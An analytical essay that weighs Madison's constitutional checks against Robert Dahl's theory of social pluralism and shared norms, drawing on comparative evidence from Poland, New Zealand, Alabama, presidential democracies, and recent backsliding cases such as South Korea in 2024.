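Carey argues that Madison wanted to restrain officials and had no plan to protect the rich. As evidence, he cites Madison's statement to the Convention on 26 June 1787 that a Senate respected for its "wisdom and virtue" could help justice prevail when a coalition threatened a minority.

Other parts of the same speech support Dahl. In his own notes, Madison says that people living in hardship may one day outnumber the comfortable and gain power through equal voting rights, and he asks how a republic can guard against this danger. In the notes of Robert Yates, a delegate from New York, Madison says that the Senate should "protect the minority of the opulent against the majority". Yates opposed the Constitution, and his notes were edited before publication, so the wording may not be exact. But Madison's own version expresses the same concern.

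Madison believed that people had a right to their property, so he would not have thought of this as protecting privilege. He could want to protect the rich from confiscation for the same reason he wanted to protect a religious minority from persecution. Dahl's word "advantages" does not convey that belief, and Carey, by emphasizing officials, leaves out Madison's fear of the poor.

Carey himself says that Madison could not think of any interest that needed special protection in the Senate, "save for southern sectional interests". Madison had told the Convention that an interest in danger of attack should have a constitutional power to defend itself, and he was comparing states with slaves to states without them. So the one exception was for the interest that depended on slavery.

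Dahl later became more sympathetic to Madison. By 1991, he thought the *Preface* had overstated Madison's hostility to majorities. In his 2005 article, he traced Madison's changes of mind about minority factions, parties and property, and wrote that after 1787 Madison held that majorities in a republic must be allowed to prevail. This view conflicts directly with the charge that Madison wanted to protect minorities from majority rule. Federman finds similar evidence in a letter Madison wrote in 1833 but never sent. Madison was responding partly to John C. Calhoun, a defender of slavery from South Carolina who wanted each major interest to have a veto over national policy. If Madison had wanted above all to protect slaveholders, he would have had good reason to side with Calhoun. Instead, he answered that majority rule was the least imperfect form of government, and that rejecting it would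 lead to anarchy or to rule by a few. He did not propose that the Supreme Court should settle conflicts between majorities and minorities.

Dahl still faulted Madison for supporting the three-fifths clause, which Madison defended in Federalist 54, and for leaving more than half of all adults out of his conception of basic rights. By the end of his life, Madison trusted majorities a good deal more than the *Preface* had suggested, but because of this exclusion, those majorities were a privileged minority of adults. If only half of all adults count, a bare majority of them is about a quarter of the adult population.

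## Social pluralism and agreement on rules: Dahl's alternative

The Senate and the Supreme Court often failed to protect the Americans who most needed protection. Dahl still thought that something restrained American rulers, and he gave most of the credit to the country's independent groups and to shared beliefs about how politics ought to work. In the *Preface* he makes a double claim about these social checks and the intragovernmental checks, such as vetoes, that Madison recommended:

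- Without social checks, it is doubtful that the intragovernmental checks would prevent tyranny.
- With social checks, it is doubtful that a country needs all of the American intragovernmental checks to prevent tyranny.

Dahl says "doubtful", not "impossible", so a few exceptions would not refute him. Because he also says "all", his second claim would still be true if a country needed independent courts but could do without a presidential veto. This makes the claim easy to defend but not very helpful to someone designing a constitution, who needs to know which checks to keep.

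Dahl also states the first claim more strongly. Wikisum quotes him as writing that without certain social prerequisites, "no constitutional arrangements can produce a non-tyrannical republic". A single republic that avoided tyranny without them would refute this stronger version.

Dahl thinks constitutional rules matter because they give some groups advantages over others, as the Senate's rules did for southern segregationists. The same notes therefore go too far in summarising the book as concluding that institutional restraints "don't matter". Dahl does deny that constitutional rules are the main reason a country stays democratic. He thinks the Constitution has lasted because American society was already democratic, and he calls crediting the Constitution with American democracy "an obvious reversal of the relation".

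### What counts as a polyarchy

Dahl and the economist Charles Lindblom brought the word "polyarchy" into modern political science in 1953 to distinguish the governments people call democracies from the democratic ideal, which perhaps no country has reached. In the *Preface*, Dahl suggested scoring a country on eight conditions and calling it a polyarchy if it scored at least 0.5 on every one. In *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*, a lecture given in Norway, Dahl (1984) dismissed this scoring as "pseudo-quantitative scholasticism" and said he had abandoned it.

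In *Polyarchy* (1971), Dahl used a simpler scheme that ranks governments on two dimensions. Contestation is the extent to which people can openly oppose the government, and inclusiveness is the share of the population entitled to take part. Britain in the late eighteenth century had a lot of contestation, but only a tiny fraction of its people could take part. The Soviet Union had universal suffrage and almost no contestation. A polyarchy ranks high on both, which in practice requires free and fair elections, a broad right to vote and run for office, free expression, sources of information outside the government's control, and freedom to form organisations. Dahl counted about two dozen polyarchies among the 140 countries that were nominally independent in 1969.

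### How independent groups restrain a government

A polyarchy also needs social pluralism, which Dahl and Lindblom defined as "a diversity of social organization with a large measure of autonomy". Soviet trade unions lacked this autonomy. Although they had tens of millions of members, they could not restrain the government because the Communist Party controlled them.

The idea that private associations protect liberty is older than Dahl. The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau had warned in the eighteenth century that a group's members may sincerely pursue a common good that harms everyone else. About seventy years later, the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville concluded from his study of America that freedom of association had become a necessary guarantee against the tyranny of the majority. Dahl sides mostly with Tocqueville. His account of how groups restrain a government can be put in four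 steps:

1. People find that they can achieve more together, so they form unions, churches, businesses, newspapers and parties wherever the law lets them.
2. These organisations have money, members and information that the government does not control.
3. Politicians who want office compete for the support of these organisations, so an official who mistreats one of them gives a rival an ally.
4. A government that wants to silence its opponents has to overcome organisations that can strike, publish and raise money against it. The more of them there are, the more suppression costs.

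Poland shows how this can work without elections or an independent legislature. In August 1980, strikes forced the Communist government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity, which had almost ten million members within about a year. The government imposed martial law in December 1981 and arrested thousands of people, but Solidarity survived underground, partly with help from the Catholic Church. After new strikes in 1988, the government agreed to negotiate, and in June 1989 it allowed partly free elections, in which Solidarity won 99 of the 100 Senate seats. Even so, one of the strongest civil societies in the Communist world could not prevent more than seven years of repression, and it succeeded only once the Soviet Union was no longer willing to send troops.

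Dahl's general rule for such cases is that a government is more likely to tolerate an opposition when it expects toleration to cost less or suppression to cost more. The more the costs of suppression exceed the costs of toleration, the better the chances of a competitive political system. Because the rule describes likelihoods, it allows for governments that miscalculate or would accept high costs rather than share power.

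In an example with invented numbers, ministers have a 50 per cent chance of losing the next election. If losing means a few years in opposition, which they count as a loss of 20, their expected loss from tolerating their opponents is 10. If losing means prison, which they count as a loss of 200, the expected loss is 100.

| What ministers expect if they lose | Expected cost of toleration | Cheaper course if suppression costs 40 | Cheaper course if suppression costs 120 |
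|---|---|---|---|
| A few years in opposition | 10 | Toleration | Toleration |
| Prison | 100 | Suppression | Toleration |

Ministers who fear prison if they lose office will tolerate their opponents only if suppressing them would do the government great harm, but much less harm is enough to deter ministers who would lose only their jobs. Dahl therefore looks for conditions that create what he calls mutual security, in which the government and the opposition need not fear each other.

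The fourth step also depends on whether organisations will defend one another. Suppose suppressing one union takes 10 units of the government's resources. If four other organisations join the fight, and each takes another 10 units to suppress, the government needs 50 at once. If the others don't join, it can suppress them one at a time, using 10 units on each.

In February 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt signed an order that the army used to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast and imprison them in camps. About two-thirds of them were American citizens. The United States had thousands of independent organisations, but few objected, and some associations of California growers, who competed with Japanese American farmers, lobbied for the removal. Within weeks, Congress passed a law to enforce the order, and the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in 1944. The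 case supports Dahl's claim that intragovernmental checks tend to fail when social checks are missing. It also shows that a plural society can leave a small and unpopular group with almost no social checks to protect it.

Organisations also need legal protection. In his 1984 lecture, Dahl observes that leaders who seize power by force usually begin by suppressing independent political organisations, as they did in Chile and Uruguay in 1973. He argues that a right to speak or organise realistically exists only if people can enforce it in court, if necessary by punishing the officials who violate it. Social checks therefore depend partly on a government institution, a court that can rule against other officials. This is consistent with the double claim, but it makes the contrast between social and constitutional restraints less sharp than the *Preface* suggests.

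### Agreement on the norms

In the *Preface*, polyarchy requires both competing groups and widespread agreement on its norms, though summaries of Dahl's alternative often mention only the groups. These norms are the eight conditions restated as rules people believe they should follow. For example, everyone's vote should count equally, and leaders who lose an election should give up their offices. Dahl expects this agreement to depend on social training, meaning what people learn from families, schools, churches and newspapers.

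Agreement on norms can restrain even an official who has no conscience. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers, clerks and judges to help, and most of them may refuse if they believe that losers should leave office. Agreement also makes it less risky to tolerate opponents. Ministers who trust their opponents to follow the rules can expect to keep their freedom and run again if they lose.

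Dahl thinks shared values restrain policy too. According to Wikisum, he argues that Americans mostly dispute alternatives "that have already been winnowed down" to those within a broad area of agreement. In 1956, for example, Republicans and Democrats argued about the top rate of income tax, but hardly anybody proposed confiscating every fortune. On this view, the rich were secure more because few voters wanted to expropriate them than because the Senate protected them. But shared values protect only the people they include, and most white southerners in 1956 agreed on segregation, which excluded Black southerners.

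Without agreement on the norms, the resources that let groups resist a tyrant also let them fight one another. Lebanon in the early 1970s had competitive elections, a lively press, and parties that drew their support from a dozen or more religious communities. Several of these parties also had militias. The civil war that began in 1975 lasted fifteen years and killed more than 100,000 people. Dahl considered the danger greatest when a population splits into two camps of similar size with strong, opposing views, as Americans did before their own civil war. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 with just under 40 per cent of the popular vote. Seven slave states declared secession before he took office, led by slaveholders who thought the defeat too dangerous to accept.

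It is hard to say how much agreement a country needs. In a 1960 study, the political scientists James Prothro and Charles Grigg interviewed registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Nearly all endorsed majority rule and minority rights in general terms, but only about half rejected limiting a city referendum to well-informed voters. Dahl could reply that people who reject a norm in an interview seldom act on that view. If so, polyarchy depends on their inactivity as well as on agreement.

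The direction of causation is also less clear than Dahl's remark about the Constitution implies. People learn norms partly by living under institutions. Americans have expected a defeated president to leave office since John Adams did so in 1801, when his term under the Constitution expired. Two centuries of practice under the same rules are a form of social training, so the Constitution probably helped create the democratic society that Dahl credits with preserving it.

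### Should most people stay out of politics?

Dahl's reliance on norms led him to the uncomfortable conclusion that wider political participation could weaken polyarchy. As Krouse describes his reasoning, surveys suggested that poorer Americans were more authoritarian and less politically active than richer ones. If many poorer Americans became active, agreement on the norms among active citizens might weaken, and Dahl expected polyarchy to decline after some lag. In *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of politics in New Haven, Connecticut, he argued that political activists supported democratic norms more firmly than other citizens did.

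Many scholars of the time had similar fears. Pateman, in *Participation and Democratic Theory*, notes that the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy after the First World War, had high rates of mass participation and collapsed into fascism. But the timing of the collapse does not fit the theory that ordinary voters were the main danger and leaders the main safeguard. In the election of November 1932, the Nazis remained the largest party, but their share of the vote fell from 37 to 33 per cent, and turnout fell too. Two months later, President Paul von Hindenburg made Adolf Hitler chancellor on the advice of a few experienced conservative politicians who thought they could control him.

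Krouse asks why Dahl did not recommend more participation and more political education, since social training was already part of his theory. Part of the answer is that Dahl then believed it was human nature for most people to find their main satisfactions in private life and turn to politics only when the government threatens something they care about. On that view, more participation would take up much of people's time and gain them little. Krouse objects that the difference between active and inactive citizens may be due largely to wealth and education, which a country can change.

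### Minorities rule

If most citizens are inactive most of the time, it is not obvious who governs. In the chapter of the *Preface* on what he calls the American hybrid, Dahl answers that majorities rarely do. An election shows which candidate voters prefer, but seldom what most of them want on a particular policy. For example, three groups might each make up 25 per cent of voters and care intensely about a different proposal that everyone else mildly opposes. A candidate who promises all three could win 75 per cent of the vote, even though 75 per cent of voters oppose each proposal.

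Dahl therefore describes the difference between dictatorship and polyarchy, in words Krouse quotes, as one between "government by a minority" and "government by minorities". Elections and constant competition between politicians increase the size, number and variety of the minorities whose wishes leaders have to consider. Polyarchy does not give each minority the veto that Calhoun had wanted. A group may lose on an issue it cares about, but leaders who ignore too many groups risk losing office.

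In another passage that Krouse quotes, Dahl adds that "any active and legitimate group" in the American system can probably make itself heard "effectively" at some point before officials decide. By "effectively" he means that officials expect to suffer in some way if they don't satisfy the group, and this expectation is an external check by his own definition. By "legitimate" he means that most politically active people accept the group's activity as proper. Dahl acknowledges that some groups did not qualify, since Black southerners had until recently not been an active group and Communists were not a legitimate one. A group that most politically active citizens despise may therefore get no hearing, even though such a group is often the one that most needs protection from tyranny.

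Dahl says he is describing this system without judging whether it is desirable. Krouse does not believe him, because Dahl also praises the system for encouraging moderation and keeping the peace, and calls the hearing it gives to groups "no mean thing".

### Unequal groups and missing issues

Schattschneider, who had doubted that Madison needed separated powers, also doubted that pressure groups represented the public. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), he wrote that in the pluralist heaven "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent". In a list of organisations that had reported lobbying Congress between 1946 and 1949, he found that 825 of the 1,247 entries represented business. He estimated that about 90 per cent of Americans could not get into the pressure system.

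The number of organisations doesn't measure their influence, since one union with a million members may matter more than fifty trade associations. But there is good reason to expect business to be better organised. If a tariff raises prices by two dollars a year for each of 100 million people and gives 20 companies an extra 5 million dollars each, the public loses twice as much as the companies gain. Yet each company gains enough to justify hiring a lobbyist, while few consumers would spend an afternoon fighting over two dollars. Schattschneider's remedy was to widen the conflict. The weaker side in a private dispute can gain by drawing in the public, and he thought competing political parties were the best way to do this.

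The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made a different objection in "Two Faces of Power" (1962). Dahl had studied power in New Haven by asking who won decisions about urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. He found that mostly different people had influence in each area, so no single elite ran the city. Bachrach and Baratz replied that powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up for decision. A researcher who studies only officials' decisions will miss this kind of power and may wrongly conclude that nobody holds it.

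From 1836 to 1844, the House of Representatives openly kept antislavery petitions off its agenda, with rules that set them aside without discussion. Such suppression is usually harder to prove, because issues can also fail to come up when nobody cares about them. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson tried to address this problem by comparing two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed an air pollution law in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson found that the company had hardly needed to fight the proposal, because local leaders anticipated its reaction. Two cities are too few to rule out other explanations, but indifference is not a very convincing one, since residents of both were breathing similar air.

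This objection weakens the third step in Dahl's account of how groups restrain rulers. Rival politicians will take up a group's complaint only if they expect to gain by it. When every serious candidate depends on the same employer, competition among them may not help the people exposed to smoke from that employer's operations.

### How much influence do average citizens have?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested the influence of different groups on a much larger scale in "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether people favoured a proposed change in national policy. For each question they estimated support among people with average incomes and among those at the 90th percentile. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries, and checked whether the government adopted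 the change within four years.

Gilens and Page found that average citizens' preferences, considered alone, were related to policy. Affluent people and interest groups still had substantial effects when all three influences were considered together, but the effect of average citizens almost disappeared. The government adopted about 18 per cent of changes that only a fifth of affluent people supported, compared with about 45 per cent of those that four-fifths supported. Business groups' positions also tended to run slightly against what average citizens wanted.

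Critics have challenged the method. People with average and high incomes agree about most policies, so it is hard to tell whose preferences influence the government. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulated data to argue that a model like theirs can understate the influence of average citizens. In "When Do the Rich Win?" (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same 1,779 questions and found that majorities of the two income groups disagreed on only 185. The affluent got their way in 53 per cent of these cases and the middle-income group in 47 per cent.

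Counting wins also treats a disagreement of two percentage points like one of forty, and ignores that a win for the affluent on taxes may matter more than several wins for the middle on minor questions. People at the 90th percentile are far from being the richest Americans, whose influence neither analysis measures. The data also leave out issues that pollsters never asked about, the problem Bachrach and Baratz raised. The finding that average citizens have almost no influence of their own is therefore doubtful, but the evidence that organised groups and affluent people have more than an equal share of influence is stronger.

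Even the original finding would not contradict Dahl's claim that majorities rarely rule. But it would count against his claim that a wide variety of minorities do, because the influential minorities would mostly be business groups and wealthy people.

### What Dahl conceded

Dahl came to agree with much of this criticism. In a 1965 essay that Krouse quotes, he asked whether anyone with democratic beliefs could be satisfied with the American system "simply because it is not an oligarchy". In a 1976 preface to their 1953 book, he and Lindblom said they had been wrong to treat business as an ordinary interest group that merely had more power than the rest. Governments depend on businesses to invest and employ people, so officials have a reason to please businesses even when businesses don't lobby them.

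In *After the Revolution?* (1970), Dahl argued that large corporations are political bodies because their managers exercise authority over other people. He considered putting representatives of affected groups on company boards but preferred to let workers govern their own firms, even if productivity fell modestly. He also wanted more direct participation in public life, through neighbourhood governments, smaller cities and choosing some citizens by lot. Krouse argues that this was a sharper break with the *Preface* than Dahl admitted. If participation is only a way to get policies people want, it makes little sense to accept both more meetings and lower output. Dahl must have come to value participation partly for its effect on the people who take part.

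By his 1984 lecture, Dahl was listing the harm that independent organisations can do. When some interests can organise easily and others can't, these organisations may help preserve unjust inequalities. They may also encourage citizens to think too narrowly about their interests, as Rousseau had feared. And they may push politicians towards quick benefits for a few well-organised people at the expense of larger benefits for everyone else.

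Dahl also worried that voters could lose control of public decisions altogether. The political scientist Stein Rokkan had shown that Norway's elected cabinet had to bargain over economic policy with organised labour, business and farmers. In the United States, congressional committees, government agencies and interest groups settled many policies among themselves, with less public attention. Dahl distinguished these arrangements from delegation, in which voters and their representatives can take a power back. He admitted he knew of no satisfactory way to reconcile them with democratic principles, but still thought them much better than an authoritarian government that suppressed independent groups.

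These concessions do not overturn the double claim. Organised interests can win far more than their share of tax breaks and subsidies in a country where nobody goes to prison for criticising the government. But private organisations can also take away people's rights themselves. In Harlan County, Kentucky, in the 1930s, coal companies paid most of the deputy sheriffs, who beat and shot union organisers. The companies were independent of the national government and had plenty of resources of their own, so they met Dahl's conditions for a social check. The county's miners won a union contract in 1938, after a Senate committee exposed the payments and federal prosecutors put companies and deputies on trial.

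## Constitutional structure or social conditions: what comparisons show

Federal officials stopped the violence in Harlan County, while Solidarity outlasted a Polish government that no independent court or legislature restrained. The Kentucky case favours Madison and the Polish one favours Dahl, and anyone could go on collecting examples for either side. A better test compares places that have similar restraints of one kind but differ in the other. There are four combinations:

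| | Strong checks among officials | Weak checks among officials |
|---|---|---|
| Strong social pluralism | Madison and Dahl both expect little tyranny. Case: the United States since 1965 | Dahl expects little tyranny, and Madison expects officials to abuse their power. Case: New Zealand |
| Weak social pluralism | Dahl expects the checks to fail, and Madison expects them to restrain officials at least somewhat. Cases: the American South before 1965, some Latin American republics | Both expect tyranny. Case: the Soviet Union |

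Madison and Dahl expect the same result in countries with both constitutional and social restraints, or with neither, so these countries cannot settle the dispute. The two disagree most clearly about a plural society whose officials cannot block one another. They disagree less about a society with strong constitutional checks and few independent groups, because Madison never claimed that vetoes could replace a variety of interests.

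Researchers filling in a table like this have to rate the groups and the checks before they look at how the government behaved, because otherwise it is easy to cheat. If a researcher decides that a society was not really plural because its government was oppressive, no case can count against Dahl. A Madisonian can cheat in the same way by calling checks weak whenever they fail.

### A plural society with few checks

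In a parliamentary system, the same majority usually controls the legislature and the executive. New Zealand placed fewer limits on that majority than most. It abolished its upper house at the end of 1950, its courts cannot strike down statutes, and until 1996 its voting method usually gave one party a majority of seats. A united cabinet could therefore pass almost any law. But judges were independent, so no one body held legislative, executive and judicial power. The country also had strong unions, farmers' organisations, churches and newspapers.

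New Zealand stayed free, but its record includes abuses that an additional check might have prevented. During a dock dispute in 1951, the government used emergency regulations to ban publications that supported the dockworkers and to make it an offence to give the dockworkers food. It then called an early election and won.

In 2003, New Zealand's Court of Appeal ruled that Māori groups could ask a court to recognise customary ownership of parts of the foreshore and seabed. The next year, Parliament passed a law overriding the ruling. About 15,000 people marched in protest, and a junior minister resigned to found the Māori Party. In 2011, a government that relied partly on that party's support repealed the law and restored the right to go to court. Dahl could cite the march and the new party as social checks that worked. A Madisonian would reply that they took seven years, and that a court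 with the power to strike down the law might have stopped it at once.

### Do presidential democracies break down more often?

In "The Perils of Presidentialism" (1990), the political scientist Juan Linz argued that separating the executive from the legislature can make a democracy more fragile. The president and the legislature can each claim that the voters chose them, and there is no democratic principle for deciding who should prevail when they disagree. Because the president serves a fixed term, the country cannot easily replace a failing government. Parties also can't share the presidency, so losing it is a serious setback.

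Presidential democracies have worse survival rates than parliamentary ones. José Antonio Cheibub, in *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007), studied every democracy that existed between 1946 and 2002. In a given year, a parliamentary democracy had a 1.71 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship, compared with 4.16 per cent for a presidential one. If those risks stayed constant, a parliamentary democracy would last 58 years on average and a presidential one 24.

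Cheibub doubts that presidential institutions cause the difference. He breaks Linz's explanation into steps that he can test separately:

1. Presidents keep their jobs without the legislature's support, so they have little reason to form coalitions.
2. Many of them therefore govern without a legislative majority.
3. Presidents without a majority cannot get their laws passed.
4. The resulting deadlock makes these democracies more likely to collapse.

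He finds that presidents form coalitions less often than prime ministers do, but more often than Linz's theory implies. Presidents who govern alone and whose parties lack a majority pass their laws about as successfully as majority coalitions do. Presidential democracies have survived with and without majority governments.

Cheibub's explanation is that democracies are fragile when they follow military rule, and that presidential constitutions are more common in countries where the army has ruled. Invented numbers can illustrate how this could produce the whole difference. Suppose every democracy, whatever its constitution, has a 5 per cent annual risk of collapse if it follows military rule and a 1 per cent risk if it follows civilian rule. If 75 per cent of presidential democracies follow military rule, their average risk is 4 per cent. If only 20 per cent of parliamentary democracies do,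 their average risk is 1.8 per cent. Presidential democracies would then collapse more than twice as often, even though the presidency did no harm.

The evidence for this explanation is disputed. *Democracy and Development* (2000), which Cheibub wrote with Adam Przeworski and others, had found that presidential democracies broke down sooner even among democracies with the same kind of origin. *Measuring the Presidential Risk Factor*, a graduate conference paper, also questions Cheibub's conclusion. In *Juan Linz, Presidentialism, and Democracy*, Scott Mainwaring and Matthew Shugart largely agree with Linz but think much depends on the kind of presidency and the parties.

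Military rule may also result partly from presidential government. In Brazil, conflict between President João Goulart and Congress helped bring on the 1964 coup, and the military governed until 1985. The earlier presidential system may therefore have helped cause the military past of the democracy that followed. A researcher who compares only democracies with similar military pasts would miss that harm.

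Which of them is right matters less for Dahl's argument, because neither Linz nor Cheibub finds that a separately chosen president makes democracy last longer, the result a defender of the American design would hope for. This supports Dahl's view that a plural society may not need every American check. But the parliamentary countries had checks too, such as courts and coalition partners. A democracy can also survive while oppressing people. The United States counts as a surviving democracy for the whole period, including the years when southern states kept most Black citizens from voting.

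### Separated powers without an opposition

Several Latin American countries copied much of the American Constitution, and their experience shows how a similar design worked in other societies. Argentina's constitution of 1853 provided for a president, a two-chamber congress and a supreme court. The armed forces overthrew the government six times between 1930 and 1976.

Checks among officials failed in Argentina even though, by the 1940s, it had a large union movement and powerful organisations of landowners and manufacturers. Its problem was closer to a lack of agreement on the rules, since some of these groups welcomed coups against their rivals. Dahl considered such agreement essential too. Costa Rica's 1949 constitution also provided for a separately elected president, but it banned a standing army. The country has held free elections ever since, as one would expect from Cheibub's explanation.

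The American South is a closer comparison, because southern states shared a national constitution with the rest of the country and each had its own governor, legislature and courts. Between 1890 and 1910, these states disenfranchised most Black voters through poll taxes, literacy tests and similar rules. Democrats then won nearly every state office for half a century. In *Southern Politics in State and Nation* (1949), the political scientist V. O. Key found that loose Democratic factions competed for office but seldom lasted long enough to give voters a real opposition.

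In Alabama, the branches of state government failed to check one another. In 1956, the state's attorney general asked a state judge to stop the NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation, from operating there. The judge agreed, and fined the NAACP $100,000 when it refused to hand over its members' names. The state's highest court declined to review the fine. These officials belonged to different branches, but they all depended on a mostly white electorate, so none gained anything by defending the NAACP. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in the NAACP's favour in 1958, but Alabama's courts kept it out of the state until 1964.

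This is good evidence for Dahl's claim that checks among officials tend to fail without social checks. But Madison could reply that federal institutions did eventually intervene, as his case for a large union would suggest. After the Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests and sent federal examiners to register voters, the share of Mississippi's Black adults who were registered rose from about 7 to about 60 per cent in roughly two years. White Mississippians had not lost their prejudices in that time, so the legal change must have caused much of the increase. But Congress passed the law after civil rights organisations had marched at Selma and the police had beaten the marchers in front of television cameras.

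### Rights with organisations behind them

The legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg have studied whether rights written into a constitution change what governments do. Chilton's *How Constitutional Rights Matter* describes the evidence behind their 2020 book of the same name. The evidence includes the constitutional rights of 194 countries from 1946 to 2016, a survey experiment in Turkey, and case studies in countries such as Russia, Poland, Colombia and Tunisia. They compared the rights each constitution promised with how well the government respected them.

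Chilton and Versteeg, in *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, report that most constitutional rights seem to make little difference in practice. As far as they can tell, putting free speech, free movement or a ban on torture in a constitution does not improve a country's record on those rights. The exceptions are the rights to form unions, form political parties and practise a religion, which are associated with better protection in practice. They had earlier tested six political rights in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), where they proposed distinguishing rights that organisations exercise from rights that individuals exercise.

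They attribute the pattern to two problems that citizens face when a government breaks the rules. People have to agree that it has done so, and then enough of them have to risk protesting, suing or striking. A union can help with both by telling its members that a new law violates the constitution and assuring them that they won't be alone on the picket line. A prisoner tortured by the police usually has no such organisation, and the groups that might defend him depend on people who care about strangers' rights.

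This result supports both Madison's view that a written limit alone is a parchment barrier and Dahl's view that independent organisations provide much of the restraint on government. The constitution still matters in this account, because recognition in the text gives a union or church a stronger claim when the government tries to close it. Chilton and Versteeg describe the rights of such organisations as "speed bumps", which slow a government down but cannot stop one determined to repress people.

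*Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights* presents data suggesting that independent courts do not make governments more likely to respect constitutional rights. One reason it offers is that judges who too often obstruct elected officials risk retaliation. This finding weakens the case for relying on courts as the main safeguard, though an average over many countries can hide cases in which a court mattered a great deal.

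Longer lists of rights may even do harm. Chilton and Versteeg (2025), in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, argue that governments can use one right as an excuse for ignoring another they dislike. A government might cite a right to dignity to justify censorship, for example. Chilton and Versteeg study this with a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile, comparisons across countries from 1946 to 2018, and a case study.

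All of this evidence is weak on cause and effect. A country with powerful unions is more likely both to write union rights into its constitution and to respect them, so the text itself might add little. The measured effect may also be smaller for free speech because nearly every constitution promises it, even in dictatorships, which leaves few countries without the promise for comparison.

### A constitution as a signal

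The strongest middle position is that constitutional structure works by helping separate groups in society act together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials will respect limits only if doing so is in their interest, which it is if they expect enough people to resist when they go too far.

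Suppose a ruler takes 3 units of wealth from each of two groups. Resisting costs a group 1 unit. If both resist, the ruler falls and they get their wealth back, but if only one resists, the ruler stays and keeps everything. The numbers are invented, but the structure follows Weingast's argument. One group's result depends on what the other does:

| This group's choice | The other group resists | The other group does nothing |
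|---|---|---|
| Resist | Loses 1 | Loses 4 |
| Do nothing | Loses 3 | Loses 3 |

A group does better by resisting if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other group will join, and better by doing nothing if it thinks the chance is lower. So two societies with the same groups and the same dislike of tyranny can end up with opposite results, just because people in one of them expect help.

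A clear constitutional rule can raise that expectation. If the rule bars holding anyone in jail for more than two days without a charge, everyone can see when a ruler breaks it on the third day. A ban on "unreasonable" detention is much less useful because groups may disagree about what counts as unreasonable. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Gillian Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) applies similar reasoning to law more generally. On this view, a court without soldiers can still matter by announcing that someone has broken the rules.

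A ruler can still attack the groups one at a time. If the ruler takes 3 units from one group and leaves the other alone, the second group loses 1 by helping the first and nothing by not helping. It has a selfish reason to help only if it may be the next victim and will need help in return. If helping now would prevent a later loss of 3, it is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above one in three. If the ruler also pays the second group 1 unit not to help, the chance has to be above two in three. The removal of Japanese Americans in 1942 may have met so little resistance because most white Americans did not expect the army to remove them next.

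Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution. Charles II attacked the Whigs, his opponents in Parliament, while the Tories mostly supported him. His brother James II then threatened the Tories too, and leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to intervene in 1688. In 1689, Parliament adopted a Bill of Rights that listed James's abuses. A later king who repeated one of them would have violated a limit that both parties had agreed on.

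*Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability* (Ingham 2025) adds a reason to worry about legal acts that many people think are illegal. In 2016, for example, Senate Republicans refused to hold hearings for President Barack Obama's Supreme Court nominee. When officials do such things, some citizens protest and others do not. Each side then has grounds to suspect that the other cares more about its party than about the rules. In the example above, a group that once saw a 50 per cent chance of help might now see a 25 per cent chance, and would then do nothing even when the ruler openly broke the rules.

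Ingham argues that an aspiring autocrat can cause this doubt on purpose. But he doesn't conclude that democrats should always hold back, because restraint sometimes helps one part of a democracy and weakens another.

Weingast's model fits the double claim from the *Preface* well, since in the model a constitution has no effect unless groups are willing to enforce it. It also gives written rules a larger role than Dahl did, because two equally plural societies could differ if only one has rules that help people coordinate. The model gives less reason to expect protection for a group whose support no other group expects to need, such as Black Southerners under segregation.

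### Why the two are hard to separate

Plural societies also tend to choose constitutions with checks and to keep them. Groups that fear one another have reason to demand vetoes and independent courts at a constitutional convention, and they can later defend these arrangements against a ruler who wants to remove them. Even if the checks themselves did nothing, countries with checks would still have less tyranny on average, because more of them would be plural.

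Governments can also affect how plural a society is. Alabama's officials kept the NAACP out for eight years, so the state was partly responsible for the weakness of organised opposition there. Someone who scored Alabama as a weakly plural society in 1960, and used that to explain its government's unrestrained power, would be treating a result of that power as its cause.

Sudden changes in the rules help with this problem, because a society's groups and beliefs usually change more slowly than its laws. The rise in Mississippi's voter registration is therefore better evidence for the effect of law than a comparison of Mississippi with Norway. Even in Mississippi, though, the organisations that pressed for the law also helped people register.

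### Which restraints held in recent cases?

Elected leaders have recently weakened many democracies without a coup. In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, Przeworski (2024) adopts a definition of this backsliding as the gradual decay of competitive elections, freedom of speech and association, and the rule of law. He warns that a majority may keep supporting a government that delivers what it wants, even as the government dismantles the limits on its own power. He cites work by Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik, whose 2020 survey experiment found that American candidates lost, on average, only about 12 per cent of their vote share for taking an undemocratic position.

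Neither parliamentary nor presidential government has reliably prevented this. In Hungary's 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's alliance won about 53 per cent of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats in the single-chamber parliament. The alliance passed a new constitution the following year without opposition votes. Venezuela elected its president and legislature separately, but Hugo Chávez replaced its constitution in 1999, his first year in office.

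South Korea's restraints held. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and banned political activity, including the National Assembly's. Crowds gathered at the Assembly building while legislators climbed fences to get in, and many soldiers moved slowly. Within about three hours, 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution required him to comply, and he did before dawn. The Assembly impeached him that month, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025.

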